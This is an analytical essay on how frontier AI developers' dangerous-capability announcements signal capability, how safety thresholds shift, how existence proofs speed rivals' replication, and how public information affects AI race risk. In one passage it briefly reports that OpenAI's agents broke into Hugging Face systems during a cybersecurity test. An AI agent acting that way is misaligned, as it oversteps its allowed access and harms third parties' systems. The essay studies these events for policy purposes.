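When a developer announces that a model is dangerous, it also reveals that the model is powerful. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, it presented the model's hacking ability as a reason to restrict access. Investors were soon offering to back the company at a valuation of $800 billion, "not unrelatedly" according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). A precautionary announcement can also improve a developer's reputation for responsibility. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the practice to others.

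The developer also has to pay for safeguards, which can make the product worse. After designating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, OpenAI began sending suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. Customers doing legitimate security work may therefore get a weaker model than the one they chose.

These costs make an announcement credible only if a developer without the capability would be unwilling to pay them. Suppose an announcement is worth 10 units to a developer in new customers and investment, and the safeguards cost 4. A developer that knows its model is harmless still gains 6 by announcing, so rivals should give the announcement little weight. If the safeguards cost 12, the same developer would lose 2 by bluffing. A developer with a dangerous model would still pay, because releasing it without safeguards might bring an expected loss of 20 from lawsuits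 and public anger.

However, a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous may also pay for safeguards. If it thinks the model is dangerous with probability p, and the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, then announcing is worth 10 − 12 + 20p, which is positive whenever p is above 0.1. Expensive safeguards show that a developer takes the possibility seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has the capability.

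The early designations placed a fairly light burden on developers. Anthropic described the extra computing its ASL-3 classifiers needed as moderate, and OpenAI expected to reroute a very small portion of traffic. The Critical designation was more disruptive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. It also began monitoring all outside use of Astra with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) called "significant compute cost". OpenAI separately paused some of its training for two weeks because its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, so a rival should not attribute that pause to the designation.

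Evidence that outsiders can check makes an announcement more convincing than its cost does. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its private test to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws are real but not that the model found them without help.

Announcing a capability may also draw political scrutiny, but high capability does not reliably lead to it. In June 2026, OpenAI updated its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on the CyberGym hacking test and rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model drew far less fanfare and political pushback than Anthropic's models had, and that this raised questions about what had worried the Trump administration. If the way a company announces a capability affects how much scrutiny it receives, companies have a reason to announce quietly.

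### Thresholds that change or do not match

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be very expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on them. Because a CB-2 announcement would now commit Anthropic to less than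 it recommends, a rival has less reason to treat the announcement as proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

The definition of CB-2 has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, it has concerned whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Soon afterwards, it put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A competitor that remembered the old wording might have taken this to mean that the model had crossed the threshold.

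Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. Part of this threshold concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, if effective computing power (actual computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

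In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, they have doubled the rate. But progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not crossed. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold. A rival cannot treat this as a repeat of the February measurement for Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic used an earlier definition and said its assessments were already more subjective than it would like.

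Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In biology, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 assume slightly different users, while Google DeepMind's first level requires a substantial increase in the ability of actors with few resources to cause mass casualties, so a model could reach one of these levels and not another. The areas covered also change. The four in Google DeepMind's August 2025 card included deceptive alignment, meaning a model's ability to deceive its overseers. By November, the company listed harmful manipulation as the fourth area and had moved misalignment to a separate, exploratory approach.

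A label's meaning may also change in practice. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which OpenAI's models would be unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI released a Critical model after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The label therefore indicates the underlying model's capability, but a rival cannot use it to predict whether the product will be released.

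Results below a threshold are often harder to interpret than results above it. In the summary table of the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind listed the hacking scores and the verdict that the model had not reached the critical level, but not the score that would have changed the verdict. Readers therefore can't tell whether solving 3 of 13 hard challenges is far below the threshold or just under it. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 was more useful to the public and also to competitors, who learned the specific task that OpenAI's best released model still failed.

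Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its predefined levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish.

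### Whether rivals have reacted

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer changed its research, spending or release dates because a competitor announced that a model had crossed a threshold. The closest case is Mythos, although Anthropic was announcing a capability more than a threshold. OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week later, and several news outlets presented it as a response. But heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* reported that OpenAI offered the model through a restricted-access programme launched in February. A week is also far too short to develop such a model from scratch. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release something similar, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI was already close. OpenAI had probably been working on these capabilities before the announcement.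 Mythos may have affected when OpenAI released its model or how it presented it, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

There is better evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies have since built classifiers against biological weapons much like its own. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and companies facing the same risk might have developed similar measures independently. Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but says this mostly did not happen.

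A rival's announcement could release Anthropic from a commitment in its current policy to delay its own work. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a competitor's announcement of a similar crossing could change that belief. Anthropic would first have to decide whether the competitor's threshold was equivalent to its own, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in.

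## How proof that a capability exists speeds its replication

An existence proof is evidence that something can be done, whether or not it shows how. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser and could write attacks to exploit such flaws. Anthropic did not publish its training method, but other developers now knew that some method worked. This knowledge may help a rival work faster, even if the rival never discloses a change of plans.

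### How a proof changes a rival's research

Proof that a capability exists matters most to a laboratory that is unsure whether to pursue it. Suppose a research programme would cost 30 units and return 100 if it succeeded. At a 25% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −5, so the programme is not worth funding. If a competitor then demonstrates the capability and the laboratory raises its estimate to 90%, the expected gain becomes 60. The programme is worth starting at any chance above 30%, so a laboratory whose estimate was already just below that needs only modest evidence to begin.

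The chance of success depends on whether the capability is achievable at all and on whether this particular laboratory could achieve it. A competitor's demonstration shows only that it is achievable. A laboratory short of chips or experienced engineers might still have only a 30% chance of success. If an attempt costs 30 and success pays 100, that laboratory would expect to break even, so it would have no reason to start. The reward may also shrink because a competitor succeeded first. If coming second pays 30 instead of 100, even a laboratory with a 90% chance of success would lose 3 on average.

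Once managers believe a goal is achievable, they can move money, computing power and staff towards it, even without knowing any technical details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research.

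Researchers also respond differently to failure when they know a solution exists. Suppose a team has four candidate methods and thinks there is an even chance that one of them works. After two have failed, there is a one in three chance that one of the other two works, and the team might reasonably give up. If the team knows that one of the four must work, each remaining method has an even chance, so it carries on.

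A rival team can learn which methods to skip from incidental details published with the proof that a capability exists, but not from the proof alone. For example, Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, so a team building a specialised hacking system could infer that it might not need one.

A demonstrated task can then become a target for training. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. By June, outsiders could measure much of this skill. ExploitBench, the browser test later used to test Astra, is one of those compiled in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It scores a model on 16 capabilities, the last of which is running an attacker's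 code. A developer whose model never completes an attack can still tell from its scores on the earlier capabilities whether training is helping.

### The atomic bomb and the Smyth Report

The idea that a capability's existence is a secret dates from the early nuclear age. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a book chapter from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared science to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. He argued that the largest single piece of information anyone could make public about atomic explosives was, similarly, that they exist. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer "is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." Once scientists knew a bomb was possible, he expected that those anywhere in the world would need only a few years to build one.

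The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This fits Wiener's prediction, but the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes several other causes. Soviet physicists had begun work on the problem midway through the war, and Soviet agents inside the American project were sending back details. The Soviet leadership therefore had good evidence that a bomb was feasible before the public did. Hiroshima did change the scale of the effort. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb. He could then force the whole economy to serve the project, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and ignore the needs of an impoverished population.

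According to Gordin, the greatest delays came from a shortage of uranium and a ruined heavy industry. The United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. No country has built a bomb faster than the Americans, who took three and a half years, although every later country knew from the start that it could be done. Wiener's "fifty per cent" may be right for a scientist's thinking, but it is too high for a whole programme if most of the time goes into mines and factories.

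Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government also published an official history of the atomic bomb project, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Nuclear Museum notes that the Smyth Report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect technical details but let Smyth explain which ways of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought newspaper readers could soon work that out. Critics objected that the broad picture was the valuable part, because a country that knew which approach to take would find the details on its own.

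Soviet readers studied the Smyth Report closely. The first edition included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which the products of fission hinder further fission, had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published a month later left the sentence out. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation in 1948, he found the sentence in it, although the translators had otherwise followed the Princeton text. An engineer who read it would know to allow for the effect.

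The Smyth Report confirmed that an atomic bomb could be built, and it also pointed to methods that worked and at least one pitfall. The Soviet programme had spies' reports as well, so nobody can say how much time the Smyth Report saved it.

Wiener also described a case of replication without disclosure. During the war, a type of equation that he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the teams from learning of each other's results, so each had to solve it separately. Wiener put the resulting delay at six months to a year, and probably more. Able people working on similar problems often reach the same answer, so a rival that succeeds soon after an announcement may have done so independently.

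### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The most detailed study of this question in AI concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents Ben Cottier's 2022 research on nine such models, including GPT-3. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, after 23 months and gave researchers access to it.

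Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He first extended earlier trends in computing power and found that a model of GPT-3's size had arrived about 11 months earlier than expected. He then adjusted this number after talking to people in the field. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. A researcher at another laboratory thought it had moved other developers forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising.

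Cottier acknowledged a weakness in the estimate, which is that he could not tell whether the push came from OpenAI's paper, from inside knowledge that reached other laboratories earlier, or from the excitement after publication. OpenAI had deliberately made the paper dull, and searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks. They rose sharply in mid-July, when early users began posting examples of the model writing working code. A dry technical document may therefore do little to excite investors and the public, although a competitor's researchers will read it anyway.

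Other factors also explain part of the speed. DeepMind was already developing Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 appeared. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. From this, readers could learn both that a model like GPT-3 was possible and how to build one. NVIDIA's free Megatron-LM software made models of this size easier to train, and Meta used it for OPT-175B.

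Knowing that GPT-3 existed was of limited use to a group that could not afford to copy it. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed because it could not get enough chips. Every group that succeeded had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on computing, and Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

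DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It published test scores and graphs showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, but withheld the model's raw reasoning and training recipe. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later and the full R1 on 20 January 2025. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%.

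DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning, and describes how to do this effectively as an open question. This comes close to calling o1 an existence proof. The paper also reports two failed approaches, which were grading each step of the model's reasoning and searching through a branching tree of possible answers. OpenAI's announcement had shown that longer reasoning could improve results, but not that these two approaches would fail for DeepSeek.

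However, DeepSeek had a head start. It had published its own reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, and by December it had a strong base model to apply it to. OpenAI had also revealed more than the capability's existence, because it named reinforcement learning as the source of the gains.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is another possible explanation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had learned from web pages that might include AI-written text. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, but it could have collected the visible answers.

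### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a better test because, for two months, most rivals could read about the model but not use it. Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not selling. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. Only about 40 organisations got access, although Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) lists Google, a direct competitor, among them.

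Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos in six to 18 months. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested open-source and Chinese developers could do so in six to 12 months.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios. No earlier model had completed it.

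OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement. Axios reported on 7 April that OpenAI was already finalising a model similar to Mythos, and GPT-5.5 is Spud, the model that drew on two years of research. As with GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI could have changed only the model's presentation in response. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* dates two special access levels for cybersecurity to 7 May and Daybreak, a programme for defenders that resembled Anthropic's own, to 11 May.

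GPT-5.5 was also further behind than the first comparison suggested, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck, but the newer version also completed a second exercise that no other model had solved.

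Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, which put the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's clear advantage was in writing attacks. Epoch AI thought earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a published flaw is easier than discovering one, but AISLE's work suggests that an announcement can also prompt people to look for abilities in models they already have.

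#### Qihoo 360

The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 has linked its work to Mythos most openly. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes two 360 products, one that searches for flaws and one that automates defence. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones, and said that 360 made up for this with security expertise and automated tools. He argued that China could not wait for its models to catch up before looking for flaws.

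360 began this work before Anthropic announced Mythos. By April, it was calling AI the "core engine" of its search for flaws, according to a study by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich that Insurance Journal (2026) described. 360 made its claims in the weeks around the Mythos announcement, so part of what changed may have been how much it publicized the work. One claim is doubtful because Microsoft credits researchers in Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 said it had found. Benincasa told SecurityWeek that 360's system did not yet appear to match the reasoning described for Mythos, and compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work.

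#### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June. Security researchers found it as good as Mythos at some bug-finding tasks, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the model's overall cyber ability lower, as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public model from February. Both findings can be right, because Mythos stood out less at finding flaws than at other cyber tasks.

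GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, a little over four months after the Mythos announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that this model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. That was sooner than either of Anthropic's forecasts, though strength at the same task does not make the two models equal.

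Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated attacks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest exercise.

Neither Zhipu nor Moonshot appears to have said publicly that Mythos prompted its work, so the dates are the main evidence. Cottier estimated that in 2020 an experienced developer could have responded to a new result in about four months: two to prepare, one to train the model, and one to test and publish it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 came too soon to be responses to Mythos, GLM-5.3 came barely late enough that it could have been one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had enough time. The measure is rough because a developer that already has a good base model can change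 the later stages of training faster than it can start again. DeepSeek produced its preview only 69 days after o1.

### How long replication takes

Replication lag is the time between one developer demonstrating a capability and another matching it. Recent estimates for Chinese and open-weight models range from about four to ten months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate for Chinese models in general, while AISI tracks open-weight models in cybersecurity. The CAISI lags below are the intervals between the release dates of models that it rated as similar.

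| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| IAPS, 2026 | Chinese and American models | 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, cyber | about 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

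AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held since July. A steady lag means the followers are improving as fast as the leaders.

The measured lag between two developers can depend heavily on which dates are compared. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 but did not announce it for another year, so an outsider comparing publication dates would have measured a lag of 19 months. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing it. If so, the lag between the ends of the two training runs was about 14 months.

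Rivals can also hear about a model before its official announcement. Journalists reported on Mythos before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so counting from that date may understate how long rivals had to respond.

Countries and companies in the lead have often misjudged how long rivals would take to catch up. In late 1945, Groves told the US Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in secret. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate, though still too long. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been but did not foresee what Stalin would sacrifice to get it done. An AI company could make the same mistake, because it knows its own difficulties better than its competitors' progress.

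### Separating the proof from other causes

A short lag between publication and replication may not be due to the publication, because the rival might have developed the capability at the same time anyway. To estimate the effect of an existence proof, a researcher needs to know when the rival would have succeeded without it.

One way to estimate the expected schedule is to extend the earlier trend. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, leading models in general would have reached its level around November 2026. Open-weight models, which were four to seven months behind leading models, would have followed between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5, and its weights were available in November 2026, four to seven months ahead of this schedule.

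That would be expected if the announcement had sped up other developers. But Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs from three to 13 months. With a three-month lead, the schedule for open-weight models would start in November 2026, and Kimi would have been on time. The whole field may also have sped up for other reasons. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, before the Mythos announcement, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

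Comparing skills would deal with some of this. More computing power or better general methods should help a rival in most areas, while an existence proof in cybersecurity should help mainly in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, as expected if the existence proof helped. But it came out only ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, and Zhipu may already have been stronger in cybersecurity. To see whether the difference had grown, a researcher would need the same two figures for Zhipu's models from before April.

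The date a rival gained access to a model could help separate the effect of an existence proof from that of distillation. A rival can respond to the proof as soon as it reads about it, but it cannot distil from the model until it can collect the model's outputs. Improvement between April and June 2026 is therefore unlikely to have come from distilling Mythos Preview, though rivals could have distilled weaker public models.

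Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the company could identify such accounts again, it could check its logs to see whether their users had begun asking for complete attacks after the Mythos announcement. If they had, a rival would have learned from the existence proof what to collect for distillation.

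Staff moves are harder to rule out because an engineer who changes employers may bring the method as well as the news that it works. Researchers could compare rivals that recently hired from the leading developer with rivals that did not.

Another comparison would be between capabilities that developers announced at once and those they kept secret for a while, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Suppose that rivals took five months on average to match the announced capabilities and eight months to match the secret ones. The three-month difference would be an estimate of how much time an announcement saved them. That estimate would probably be too low if developers tend to hide whatever is easiest to copy, because rivals would match those capabilities relatively quickly even without being told.

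The most direct evidence would be a rival's budgets, staffing plans and computing allocations from before and after an announcement. If a laboratory had turned down a project in March and approved it in late April, citing Mythos, the effect would be hard to dispute. For GPT-3, the closest available evidence is Cottier's interviews with only a few people, about two years after the event. No comparable interviews about Mythos with staff at OpenAI, Zhipu or Moonshot appear to be public.

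## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes an AI race more dangerous

Published results may change how carefully developers work as well as how fast. A developer that learns a competitor is just behind it may shorten its safety testing to stay ahead, while one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may stop trying to win and take its time. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to find out which effect is larger, and their answers depend on what they assume about how the race works.

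### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

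A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. One example has two developers, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

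**No information.** Neither developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing whether its approach will work. If a developer lowers its caution by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

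s = μ / (e × n)

or at 1 if this is larger. In the example, s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both developers take every precaution.

**Private information.** Each developer knows only its own capability, x. A strong one can expect to win without taking risks, while a weak one has to gamble. In equilibrium,

s = x / (e × n − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is x / 2, so a developer with capability 1.5 chooses caution of 0.75.

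Under **public information**, both developers know both capabilities, and only the gap between them, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with caution s, the follower must reduce its own caution to just below s − Δ. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − Δ, whereas by losing it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking isn't worth it if s is at most Δ / e, so the leader sets its caution at Δ / e, or at 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1.

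The table gives the probability of disaster for three pairs of developers and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race much more dangerous when two strong developers are close, and makes it safe when they are far apart. On average it does harm here because close races are common. If capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only when it is weak, which requires every developer to be weak, whereas if they are public, it takes large risks whenever the top two are close.

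This difference grows as capability becomes more important. For two developers with e = 1 and μ of at least 2, the average risk is 4 / (3μ²) with private information and (3μ − 1) / (3μ²) with public information. At μ = 10, the risks are 1.3% and 9.7%.

Even in this model, public information is sometimes safer than private information. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the average risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. When cutting corners is effective, many developers that don't know how they compare with their rivals will risk it. Public information deters some of them by showing that they can't win.

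### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with AI as one example. A state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its caution, but now state 1 wins with probability

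exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly a lead in performance determines who wins. At m = 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. A performance lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning at m = 1, 82% at m = 5 and almost 100% at m = 20.

The two developers in the earlier example have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, know each other's capability and have e = 1. At m = 1, neither cuts corners, because doing so would barely improve its chances of winning, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 6% at m = 2, 55% at m = 5 and 76% at m = 20. The risk falls to the 70% in the table when the higher performer is certain to win, because the less cautious follower can no longer win by luck.

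With private information, a state's caution depends on its capability x and on F, the probability distribution of capability once luck is added:

s = (the integral of F(c)^e up to c = x) / F(x)^e

As luck disappears, the formula for caution under private information becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues found. With no information, caution is μ / (2e × [F(μ) − F(0)]). Luck shrinks the bracketed term, so states are more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

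Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on decisiveness (m), according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. When decisiveness is low, the race is perfectly safe whatever the states know. As it rises, private information is at first the most dangerous case, and public information becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this switch happens at m = 6.

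This is because close rivals who can see each other's capability respond strongly to luck. For two equally capable states with public information, the model's payoffs imply caution of 2 / (e × m), up to a maximum of 1. Halving decisiveness (m) therefore doubles their caution until they are completely safe. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and their caution rises more slowly as m falls.

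An m of 6 is very high. If two states were equally capable and one abandoned all caution while the other stayed fully cautious, the reckless one would win 99.8% of the time. The extra danger from public knowledge may also be small. With the main simulation's settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's caution affect the risk, since the side that is behind can cause an accident too. The winner's share of overall safety is γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's is 1 − γ. Each side then gets less benefit from its own caution and chooses less of it, much as countries cut their emissions too little when others share the benefit. When μ = 2, e = 1, neither side knows anything about capabilities, and luck plays no part, caution equals γ. The risk is then zero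 if only the winner's caution counts (γ = 1) and 50% if both sides' caution counts equally (γ = 0.5). The risk also rises in the private and public cases.

### How followers and leaders respond

In the models discussed so far, developers choose only how careful to be. Economists who study research races also consider how hard competitors try. News of a rival's progress can encourage a company to spend more or discourage it from continuing.

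Under the formula for winning, whether extra effort is worthwhile depends on the gap between the companies. Suppose that m = 5, the prize is worth 100, and a company can pay 15 to raise its performance by 0.2. If it is behind by 0.1, the extra effort raises its chance of winning from 38% to 62%, which is worth about 24. If it is behind by 1, its chance rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%, so it should give up. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 should also pay, because its chance rises from 62% to 82%, but a leader that is ahead by 1 can relax because it would gain less than half a percentage point.

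In its review of earlier work, *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a standard finding that matches this, that competition is most intense when firms are close. The review also covers models in which firms announce progress to make risk-averse competitors drop out. But progress can also act as an existence proof, encouraging competitors by showing that the problem is easier than they thought.

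A follower may also become more reckless as the gap widens. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier model by Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a moderately hostile follower, or one with little capability, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A published result that shows a wide gap should therefore reduce risk-taking more reliably in a commercial competitor than in a bitter enemy.

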